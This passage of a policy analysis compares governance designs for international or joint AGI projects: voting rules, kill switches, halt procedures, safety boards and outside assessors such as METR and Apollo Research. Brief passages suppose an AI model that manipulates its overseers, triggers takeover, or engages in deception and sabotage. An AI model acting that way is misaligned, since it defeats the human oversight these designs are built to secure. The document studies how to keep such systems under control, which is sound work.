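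According to MacAskill, the project's main attraction is cost-sharing if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will pay far more for security, and their allies' threats become more plausible. He thinks the project is more likely to happen if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are less likely to expect one.

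The allies have the most to offer while chips are scarce and nobody has AGI, so they should insist on the founders' count, the kill switches and the split weights before the project starts. But that is also when American leaders are least likely to see why they should agree.

### Can nine countries keep a secret?

A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's earlier report on Intelsat objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. This objection applies to every multilateral project, and the reader thought it might be reason enough to reject the idea even if all the other arguments favoured it.

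Forethought first replies that some spread of technology might be good if it kept power from becoming too concentrated. It then lists ways to limit the spread. The project could keep its membership small and require strong security from its contractors. Members could forbid frontier development without such security, and their governments could help developers protect themselves. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AGI project could share much less, for instance by giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build, and perhaps publish, their own frontier models.

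Encryption protects stored weights well against theft, because a spy who stole New Zealand's piece of the key would still need pieces from five more governments. It does little to protect ideas. An engineer who understands a new training method can take that knowledge home, and each extra country brings more engineers, officials and buildings to watch. In its 2024 paper on a single Western project, Forethought listed the smaller number of targets as a security advantage of centralising. Spreading data centres across nine countries loses some of that advantage.

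The comparison also depends on the alternative to a joint project. The joint project would probably be easier to steal from than one well-guarded American laboratory, but it may well be safer than three American companies and a European rival all racing each other.

Secrecy also makes the allies' safeguards harder to use. A leader with a kill switch needs to know what is happening inside a distant data centre, and a founder that votes on deployment needs to see the test results. The project could let a few inspectors from each founding country see everything, with a duty to report dangers but not methods. MacAskill doesn't propose any inspectors.

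### Leaving out most of the world

The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. If the realistic alternative is American control with no outside votes, giving eight allies even a limited say is an improvement.

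Forethought also makes a more controversial argument that including everyone would add little. Going from one dictator to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. This is a strange way to count, though it may be reasonable if the aim is a variety of moral views, since a few hundred million people probably hold most of the views there are. It is much less convincing as an account of whose interests the project would protect, because a Nigerian without a vote gains nothing from Canadians having one.

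The argument from democratic values is better supported. Forethought cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. That supports caution about giving formal power to authoritarian governments, but it doesn't explain why democracies such as France, Brazil and India should have to buy their votes later.

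Forethought's reasons for keeping voting weights fixed are easier to accept. With one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by increasing its population, which after AGI might include digital citizens. But Forethought admits that fixed weights can also become unfair over time.

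The critic who feared a Five Eyes dictatorship doubted that other countries would agree to this. China would want more say, Europe is increasingly wary of the United States, and Latin America and the Middle East remember American interventions. MacAskill offers them mostly money, trade and a promise to respect their sovereignty. A weakness of the promise is that the members who make it would also decide whether a country still qualified for it.

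### Bureaucracy and MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill worries that a project run by several governments could fall behind its competitors, or make a mistake so serious that AI takes over. He therefore proposes that the United States run the project day to day and involve the other governments only in major decisions.

The list doesn't apply this remedy very well. Deployment is a major decision, and developers release new versions of their models many times a year. If every version needed six founders and two thirds of the votes, the board would spend much of its time on small updates. The largest training runs are much rarer, so requiring broad agreement for them would slow the project less. The founders could approve a family of models once, let the contractor update it within limits, and use the time saved to vote on the largest runs.

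He also worries that a single project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. One reader replied that private development has the same problem, because one company could pull far ahead, and even if several companies led, their chief executives might all be Americans with similar views. Governments that share control at least have reasons to watch one another. This is a fair defence of a joint project, but it is weaker when applied to Intelsat for AGI, because a single government makes most of the decisions there.

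In Forethought's fuller version of the note, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project since the first draft. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment (making AI do what people intend). Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, because there would be less need for one developer to be far enough ahead to pause. Either would also leave cost-sharing as the main reason for the United States to join, though it would at first pay more than three quarters of the cost.

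## Open global investment: votes held by shareholders

If the main reason for a joint project is to share the cost, private investors could pay instead of governments. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The companies would have stronger internal oversight than most large firms. The government of their home country would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, companies could also buy shares, but only countries would have votes.

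Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and isn't strongly committed to it. He offers it for comparison with other designs and intends it for the period before superintelligence. He takes no position on whether one company or several should lead. His main example is a single American firm called AGI Corp.

### Who controls training and deployment

Under ordinary company law, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the top managers, and the managers run the business. Shareholders rarely vote on a product, so AGI Corp's board and managers would decide when to train and deploy a model. Bostrom suggests that the board could meet more often than usual and have resources for internal oversight, but he doesn't say what the overseers could stop. He also doesn't say who would write the model spec or decide whether to release the weights, which leaves both to the managers.

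The US Government could bar AGI Corp from selling a product, or from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. Replying to a reader, Bostrom described this as a "dual veto structure", in which a project can proceed only if both the company and the government favour it. A project run by the government alone has only one veto.

The government has that kind of veto only if the law requires a licence for each step. Without that requirement, it has only a power to halt. Bostrom mentions licences, but as a way to keep competitors out. He accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and his remedies include regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company and a permanent oversight board. The government would learn from these what was happening, but officials would also need the power to give orders.

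The company's own veto is less effective the more rivals it has, because if it refuses to build something dangerous, another company may build it for profit.

### Shares with a thousand votes

AGI Corp might have three classes of shares, all with a right to profits. A Class A share would carry one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other "key parties" could receive Class C. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

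Even so, they show how little voting power a large investment might buy. Suppose founders own 1% of the company in Class C shares, and everyone else owns Class A. For every 100 shares, the founders have 1,000 votes and the others have 99, so the founders control 91% of the vote. Bostrom would allow a single foreign country and its citizens to own perhaps 20% of the company. If all of those shares were Class A, the country and its citizens would together have 1.8% of the votes.

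One vote per share would be fairer, but a 20% shareholder might still elect nobody, because a bloc with just over half of the votes can normally fill every board seat. Cumulative voting would help because it lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. On a nine-member board, anyone with more than a tenth of the votes could then be sure of electing a director. Bostrom doesn't discuss how the company would elect its directors.

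He mentions a "golden share", which can give its holder a veto over certain decisions. If the US Government held one, it could block a training run without passing a law. Allied governments could also hold golden shares, which would be the simplest way to give them a written veto. But he regards a government golden share as a form of soft nationalisation and a step away from his model.

### How other governments could have a say

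A foreign government could buy shares, regulate AGI products in its own market or put diplomatic pressure on Washington. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a legal duty to a stated public purpose, the foreign government could sue it in an American court for neglecting that purpose. The foreign government could also rely on any treaty the United States had signed. As a last resort, it could seize any AGI Corp data centres on its territory.

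Most of these give little control over training. A French law could keep a model out of France, but the company could still train it in Texas and sell it elsewhere. A lawsuit could easily take longer than the training run.

A kill switch is the exception. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signed messages to the American data centres. The machines would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages. Cutting the connection wouldn't defeat this switch, and the same is true of the expiring permissions that could strengthen the switches in Intelsat for AGI.

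Bostrom proposes this switch to protect investors. The countries would use it if the United States tried to seize the company. But six governments could also stay silent because of an alarming test result, so the switch could be the strongest safety power the design gives foreign governments.

### Protection from the host government

Other countries will hesitate to invest if the United States might take the company once it succeeds. Bostrom proposes that American leaders publicly promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some data centres and model weights abroad, and hold intellectual property through overseas companies. Rich and influential shareholders, in America and elsewhere, would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

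Bostrom argues that American property law protects foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other countries with no remedy in American courts. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue their nuclear cooperation after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

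This is a good argument about money but a much weaker one about control, because compensation pays for the lost shares without restoring the votes. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux Nation $100 million in 1980 for land that the United States had taken a century earlier, and the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. A government that had bought shares to influence the first AGI would be in a similar position.

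The US government might not need to take the shares. A committee that reviews foreign investment can already cap foreign ownership of defence firms, or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. If it did the same with AGI Corp, foreign investors could lose their influence over the company while still receiving dividends.

The protections could also make it harder to halt training for safety reasons. Shareholders who would fight confiscation would also lose money if the government stopped training for a year, and they might lobby just as hard against a halt.

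### Against the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with three alternatives, in remarks he calls brief and tentative. The table gives his main points.

| Criterion | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to AI companies | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Government money | Massive | Massive | More than many governments could easily find |
| Setting it up | Slow and difficult | Slow and difficult | Slow, because it needs a treaty |
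| Who has influence | One country | Several countries, perhaps all | Governments, roughly by contribution |
| Secrecy | No objection | Hard with staff from many countries | No separate objection |
| Main advantage over AGI Corp | None listed | Rival powers might give up their own projects for it more readily | Greater legitimacy, and profits free of US tax |

Neither his model nor the alternatives would prevent rival projects without further measures. Most of the criteria concern whether a project could start, and a company has an advantage there. Two of his criticisms of a Manhattan Project bear directly on control. It would give one government all the power, with nobody outside that government able to refuse, and it would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States.

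His argument about control is weaker when his proposal is compared with Intelsat, which also tied votes to money. He argues that private co-owners would make the United States less likely to seize the project. But Intelsat had a list of important matters on which the United States needed other members' votes, and AGI Corp's shareholders would have no similar list, though a company's charter could easily include one. Intelsat eventually became a private company, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020.

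### Should capital decide?

The most obvious objection is that wealth would give people power over AGI. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He responds by comparing the proposal with a realistic alternative, an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For the national project it would be 0.96, even if all Americans had equal influence, because everyone else would have none.

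The measure is much less favourable to open global investment when the alternative is an international project. The nine founding countries in Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people. If all their citizens had equal influence and no one else had any, the coefficient would be 0.91, the same as for shares. Accounting for the United States' majority of the founders' votes raises it to about 0.94.

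Bostrom adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to vote. This would help, but poor countries would have to pay for a say in a risk that the company imposes on them whether or not they invest.

Another objection is that founders and early investors would dominate. One reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of catastrophe, and disliked a plan that would reward the people who did invest. Bostrom answered that society shouldn't retroactively punish people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. A higher tax would reduce a founder's gains, but the founder can still have the deciding vote. A second reader would accept the model only if existing owners lost most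 of their voting power, but forcing them to give it up would conflict with the respect for property that the model depends on.

A third reader worried that managers could make an AI favour them over everyone else, including their shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. That's fair, but shareholders would need a way to discover the bias, and might have to wait until the next election of directors to act.

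The concern about the host government's power is harder to answer. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict exports of its best AI, so China might continue its own projects even if it owned a large part of AGI Corp. He argues only that a stake in the profits might make those projects less urgent. The arrangement might also outlast its purpose. The draft treaty in Intelsat for AGI sets an end date, but AGI Corp would have none, and the owners of the world's most powerful company could resist any replacement.

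### What investors could buy in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. The sale had broken the IPO record SpaceX set in June even before the underwriters bought their extra shares, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The sale raised more than twice what CFG's European laboratory would need for its first three years, so the evidence on funding strongly favours Bostrom's model.

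The votes are another matter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them |
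| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake who are meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. It chooses most of the directors, and the co-founders can outvote everyone else on the rest. A foreign government that bought every share in the offering therefore couldn't be sure of electing a single director. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which don't carry ordinary votes.

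Public investors matter if the co-founders can't agree, because the Class F share's votes then split the same way as the Class A vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders remaining, but the trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the co-founders to largely run the company indefinitely and notes that they can overrule the trust with the employees' help. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

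This structure undermines the argument from inequality. If seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and the other 49.9% are spread as unequally as shares are worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes is 0.95–0.96, about the same as for the American national project that Bostrom considers less fair. His paper suggests letting founders keep a large degree of control to make companies more willing to sell shares to the public.

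Other leading companies give shareholders little more voting power. Bostrom notes that a few people hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, although anyone can buy shares in both companies. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed for an IPO in June 2026 but said it "may be a while". The filing is confidential, so the public can't see from it which shares would carry votes.

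Founders have little reason to offer more votes while investors will buy shares without them. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of American share offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic first marketed its shares at $70 to $78, and buyers paid more than that even though the shares will almost never decide a vote.

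## Proposals that begin with the safety authority

Most designers of joint AGI projects have given more thought to votes than to emergency stops. If a training run looked dangerous, many member governments would have little more say over it than Anthropic shareholders, who have a claim on the company's profits but almost no say over its next run. Two papers from 2025 focus more on safety powers. One models an international AI laboratory on the laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. The other explains how a junior engineer could stop a government's largest training run and how hard it would then be to restart it.

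### Borrowing from virus laboratories

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, considers how countries might design a shared laboratory if they decided to cooperate ambitiously on AI safety. It compares the laboratory with a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". The laboratory would have to protect sensitive research and have contingency plans for global security threats from advanced AI. If such a threat came from a model in someone else's data centre, the laboratory would need authority beyond its own facilities or a quick way to reach governments that had it.

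Cass-Beggs and colleagues look to Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories for both operating procedures and decision-making. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, these laboratories handle agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses under maximum containment. Hausenloy and colleagues had already used the same precedent for MAGIC. In their plan to keep research groups apart, they cite the BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan, where groups of researchers operate independently.

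Separating groups limits how much one person can leak, but it doesn't settle who can stop an experiment. In biology, the answer has depended on whether inspectors could give orders. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that she had presumably caught through an air duct from a laboratory on the floor below her darkroom. The Hoover Institution (2025) recounts that World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had told the laboratory before she was infected that its conditions were unsafe, but its staff were rushing to finish their research before it shut down.

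In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick to stop research on the most dangerous pathogens, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater. The institute complied and did not return to full operation until the following spring. American laboratories must register before they can hold these pathogens, and the CDC can suspend the registration, so one part of the government could halt another part's work.

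Smallpox research now needs similar approval from an international body, the WHO. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, so the WHO's power covers two rivals. However, it has no way to enforce that power if either government stops cooperating.

Most BSL-4 laboratories have no comparable international authority above them. SIPRI warns that high-containment laboratories have spread faster than consistent oversight, leaving it unclear how they apply safety standards. About three quarters of operating BSL-4 laboratories are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, which means that many of the people at risk have no part in running them. A joint AI project that copied the typical BSL-4 laboratory would get good containment procedures, but it would still have to decide who could overrule the director.

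Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that their proposal has limits and needs further research. The comparison with biosafety has at least two limits. First, virologists know that Ebola is deadly before they start work, so they can choose the containment level in advance. A model's abilities appear during training, so an AI laboratory would have to choose the level from a forecast and perhaps raise it partway through a run. Second, an AI laboratory usually wants people to use what it builds, whereas a virus laboratory succeeds if nothing dangerous leaves it. Biosafety rules are therefore more helpful for training and internal use than for deployment.

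Biology also has a check at the funding stage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* advises funders to assess the risks of accident and misuse before they pay for research. In a joint AI laboratory, the funders would be the member governments. They could refuse to pay for a reckless programme, but they would also want its results the most.

### A halt that starts with one engineer

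In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, without arguing that it should. The paper is about one country, so no ally has a seat or a vote. It is still useful for joint projects because it describes how a safety warning gets from the person who notices a problem to the people who decide how to respond.

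Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted by telling a designated point of contact. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while serving, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who requested the halt might have to justify it to two internal safety teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the project's Board and a senior government official within several more hours. The Board would have the final say on whether to resume.

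Toyota lets anyone on its production line stop the line in much the same way. In an AGI project, a saboteur could pretend to be worried about safety, but short halts would take up little time. If 1,000 staff each had a 1% chance of causing a needless one-hour halt in a given year, the project would lose about ten hours, or 0.1% of the year. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the safety teams would quickly review the request. Engineers could then only advise a halt, which is fine only if the danger develops slowly enough for a review.

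It's not entirely clear what happens to a pause if nobody responds. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, which suggests that a pause might lapse without it. But resuming a run requires a supermajority vote of the Board, which suggests that the run stays off until the Board acts. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, because under the first a manager could restart a dangerous run by not responding.

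The President could also halt a run but could not order the Board to restart one. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so a halt order would have to go through the same point of contact. Both the President and the most junior engineer would depend on one person to carry out a halt. Giving a second person the same authority would be an easy precaution.

### A board that can refuse

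The Board would vote at four checkpoints:

1. before the main phase of training
2. after that phase, before further training to refine the model
3. before the project uses the model internally, for example in its own research
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each of the four checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would stop there. The third checkpoint covers the internal use that might happen without a vote under Intelsat for AGI. None of the four covers selling access to the public or releasing model weights, so a joint project with customers would have to add checkpoints for both.

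Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts on the Board and an act of Congress to make their decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Manhattan Project as the example to avoid, because the four physicists who advised its Interim Committee weren't full members and the committee didn't have to follow their recommendations. The proposal's preferred model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members are appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. It has at most five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. However, the Energy Department has to respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them.

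| Body | Power | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Halt a run briefly | Project managers, presumably |
| The President | Halt a run | Voters |
| The Board | Approve each checkpoint, halt development or deployment | The President and the Senate |
| Internal audit team | Advise, after investigating whether staff follow the safety rules | Unspecified, perhaps led by a Special Inspector General |
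| Risk monitoring team | Advise, by estimating the chance of catastrophe | Unspecified |

The two full-time oversight teams have no special power to halt anything, though their members could presumably ask for a short pause, as other staff can. The teams would depend on the Board to act on their reports.

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the Board's size or the supermajority threshold. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approval takes four votes, so any two members can block a run, and three members from the President's party can't approve one alone. But a simple majority would be enough for decisions that seem reversible, including changes to reporting requirements. Those three members could reduce the information the Board receives before votes that require a supermajority.

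Empty seats could affect decisions as much as votes. If the two-thirds rule counted only sitting members, a President who left two seats vacant would need the approval of only two people. If it counted all five seats, two vacancies would stop every run, because the three remaining members could not cast the four votes required.

The paper also doesn't specify who could dismiss a member or who would set the Board's budget. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the paper's other model for the Board, although the law lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds. If a president could remove Board members in the same way, they could refuse a training run only as long as the president tolerated the refusal.

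### Who reports to whom

Technical teams would report to the Board, chosen officials in the executive branch and both internal safety teams. They would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list, and whenever "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, had grown by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies used very different factors for their own tests, with OpenAI using two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. A 64-fold growth in effective compute would trigger six reports under OpenAI's factor, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

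Urgent warnings would follow the example of CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a three-person panel, have someone else argue their case anonymously, and appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the panel to try to settle the dispute, since some agencies' dissent channels only ensure that managers hear about it.

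The safety teams would also write a plan for using AI to do AI research, and the Board would have to approve it. The plan would contain red lines on how much authority to give AI systems and how far they could speed up research. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. A project that needed 100 reviewers at normal speed and could find only 500 should then stop at a fivefold speed-up. The paper sets no numerical limit, but one tied to the number of reviewers would be fairly easy to check. These red lines would have an independent judge, unlike the safety framework in Intelsat for AGI, which members would adopt by vote.

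### Appointing experts from several countries

A joint project could adopt the engineer's power to halt almost unchanged. The Board would be harder to copy, because a joint project has no president or senate to appoint its members. If each country appointed one expert and could replace that expert at will, the Board would become a second council of governments. If the United States appointed most of the members, the Board would give its allies little protection from American decisions.

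A better arrangement might let each country nominate experts but require two thirds of the other countries to confirm them. Members could be removable only for misconduct and serve a single fixed term, so that they had no reason to please anyone who might reappoint them. A treaty could also guarantee their budget for the whole term. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that CERN's legal status as an intergovernmental organisation and its direct funding from governments make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory. The Board would need separate protection, since an independent laboratory can still put pressure on its own safety staff.

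### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies gave outside experts considerable access in 2026, though not powers like the Board's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began a pilot in February with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed what Anthropic had written about the risks of AI that automates research, using evidence that included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report afterwards, so the advice seems to have had some effect, at least on the report.

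The published report on the pilot can omit confidential company information. METR tells readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions.

METR advises the companies and can publish its concerns, but the companies still decide whether to continue a training run or release a model. They also choose their assessors and could presumably end the arrangements.

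Publication can be uncomfortable for a company because investors and governments can read the criticism and act on it. But an assessor who finds a problem during a training run may have to write a report, negotiate redactions and wait for someone else to respond.

Much of the testing also happens late. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before deployment, and in some tests the outside teams use their own methods. In July 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, comparing it with pre-release versions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an article in favor of third-party assessments of the training runs themselves. An assessor with that access would resemble Hastings-Woodhouse's risk monitoring team, but would still need a Board to report to.

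### Should experts overrule elected governments?

One argument for giving experts binding power is that governments will want to use a model they have spent billions on, and their leaders may not understand the test results. Experts with secure jobs can deliver bad news more easily. Governments can also set limits before they are under pressure. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends agreeing on red lines before a crisis and preparing AI safety institutes to act as credible public authorities during one. An expert who enforces a red line that governments chose earlier is carrying out their decision, even if the governments now regret it.

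That argument is weaker if the experts also choose the limits. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report from the US National Research Council, which distinguished between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. Only the second requires a judgement about values. Yet the paper would have the Board set the acceptable level of risk as well as judge safety cases. AI researchers may be the best people to estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it the public should accept. It would be better for elected governments to set that level and for the Board to apply it.

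The choice of experts can also largely decide the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more about these ideas tended to see the risk differently. Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly wants Board members who understand these risks well, but a government that wanted to go faster could call this selection biased towards caution and appoint machine learning researchers with little interest in catastrophic risk.

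A safety board may also miss risks outside its own project. Suppose it thinks a run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while intelligence agencies expect a rival to attempt a similar run with a 5% chance of catastrophe unless the project finishes first. The Board would refuse the run if its limit were below 1%, even though going ahead would reduce the total risk. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave decisions about rivals to the government but admits that judgements about rivals and about safety overlap. Governments can also misjudge rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

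The hardest case is a refusal that lasts for years. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and accepts that this makes pauses likely. If the Board applied its standard strictly, five appointed experts could in effect impose a long moratorium. That might well be the right policy, but it would affect economic growth, medical research and national defence, and voters normally expect some say in these matters.

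The American design would allow an override, because Congress could amend the law that gave the Board its powers. This would be slow and public, as an override probably should be. A joint project would have to amend its treaty instead, and a single government might be able to block the amendment. Its founders would therefore need to include an override from the start, perhaps one that requires a supermajority of governments to publish their reasons and wait several months before a run could resume.

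## The same two disputes under each design

Hastings-Woodhouse's Board could keep a government's largest training run switched off for years. Few of the joint designs give anyone a comparable power, but this is hard to see because each design has its own councils, thresholds and switches. This section therefore applies the same two invented disputes to all of them.

In the release dispute, a project with nine founders has finished a model. The largest contributor wants to deploy it, and four other founders agree. The other four object, and the safety body advises against deployment. In the pause dispute, one small member wants to pause a training run, but no other member does.

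Some designs don't fit these facts exactly. The joint US-China laboratory has only two partners, so one of them objects to deployment or asks for the pause. In open global investment, the largest contributor is the largest shareholder. Hastings-Woodhouse's project belongs to one country, so an engineer asks for the pause. The table leaves out the laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues discuss, because their paper offers design considerations rather than a finished design.

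"Allowed" and "blocked" refer to the deployment in the third column and to the pause in the fourth. S marks what the designers state, and I marks an inference from it. "No rule" means the published design doesn't settle the matter.

| Design | Who controls training | Who controls deployment (release dispute) | Who can halt (pause dispute) | Safety authority | Main blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
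| Frontier AI Collaborative | Unspecified; the company if it buys access (I) | No rule | No rule | None of its own | Every decision rule |
| Allied partnership | US Government (S) | Allowed: US Government, after consultation (S) | Blocked: US Government decides (I) | US regulator, perhaps with power to approve (I) | Whether the regulator's rules bind the partnership |
| MAGIC | MAGIC (S) | Blocked: release requires verified safety (I) | No rule on who can abort a run | Power to approve, but no named judge (I) | Who judges safety |
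| *A Narrow Path* | The joint laboratory (S) | No rule on whether the Board must approve | No rule | Commission, with unclear power over the laboratory (I) | Which steps need a Board vote |
| CERN for AI (CFG) | Directors; governments for "significant" steps (S) | No rule: the supermajority has no number | Blocked: the Executive Director decides (I) | Advises (S) | Thresholds and the meaning of "significant" |
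| Brundage's project | Unspecified | No rule | No rule | None specified | Votes and thresholds |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Both governments equally (S) | No rule | No rule | None | What happens in a deadlock |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | The compute organisation (S) | Blocked, if 30% can use the off-switches (I) | Blocked: one member of nine is too few (I) | The organisation can restrict access (S) | How votes count |
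| Global AGI Agency | Unspecified | No rule | No rule | Evaluates models; seems advisory (I) | Every decision rule |
| Intelsat for AGI, summary | US, by simple majority (I) | Blocked: too few founders agree (S) | Blocked by vote (I); no rule on using a kill switch alone | None | Who can use a kill switch |
| Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty | US, by simple majority (I) | Allowed at first: two thirds of votes (I) | Blocked by vote (I) | None | Which shares carry votes |
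| Open global investment | The company's board and managers (I) | Allowed if managers agree and the US doesn't forbid it (I) | Blocked, unless the company or US agrees (I) | Internal oversight with unspecified powers | What the overseers can stop |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's US project | The Board, at checkpoints (S) | Blocked: the Board can halt deployment (I) | Allowed briefly, at one engineer's request (S) | Approves and halts (S) | The Board's size and threshold |

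### Deploying over objections

The two versions of Intelsat for AGI lead to opposite outcomes. Under the summary, deployment needs the support of two thirds of the founders. Five of nine is 56%, so the four objectors can block it regardless of how many votes the United States has.

Under the draft treaty, only votes count. If the eight smaller founders own equal shares, the United States and its four supporters have 59.5 of the 100 points. Before anyone buys the 23 points on sale, that gives them at least 77% of the votes. If the free shares carry no votes, the objectors could win only if other countries bought more than 22 of those 23 points and nearly all of those buyers voted with them.

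The objectors could also appeal to the preamble of Forethought's draft, which defines "safe" models as ones the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. But enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the objectors would need American votes to enforce it against the United States.

In the allied partnership, the United States would hear the objections and could then deploy the model anyway. Belfield predicts that the partnership would work this way but does not propose it as a clause. This is in tension with Belfield's definition of a safe project as one that deploys nothing until rigorous testing has shown it to be safe and aligned. Belfield uses the definition to compare projects, and no ally could enforce it.

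The allies' objections might still have some effect outside the project. Belfield suggests sharing redacted test results with adversaries to persuade them that the project isn't a threat. A report in which the safety body advised against deployment would do little to reassure Beijing, so the United States would have to withhold it or explain why it went ahead. Either would be politically damaging, though a determined president could accept that.

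MAGIC would probably block the deployment because of the safety advice, even if all nine founders wanted it. Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC's first scientific results "would have to be verified to pose no safety risks" before release. It would be strange to apply a weaker rule to a general-purpose model. In *Taking control*, Miotti would let innovation proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. If both groups must agree, the experts could block the deployment alone, but Miotti doesn't say that they must.

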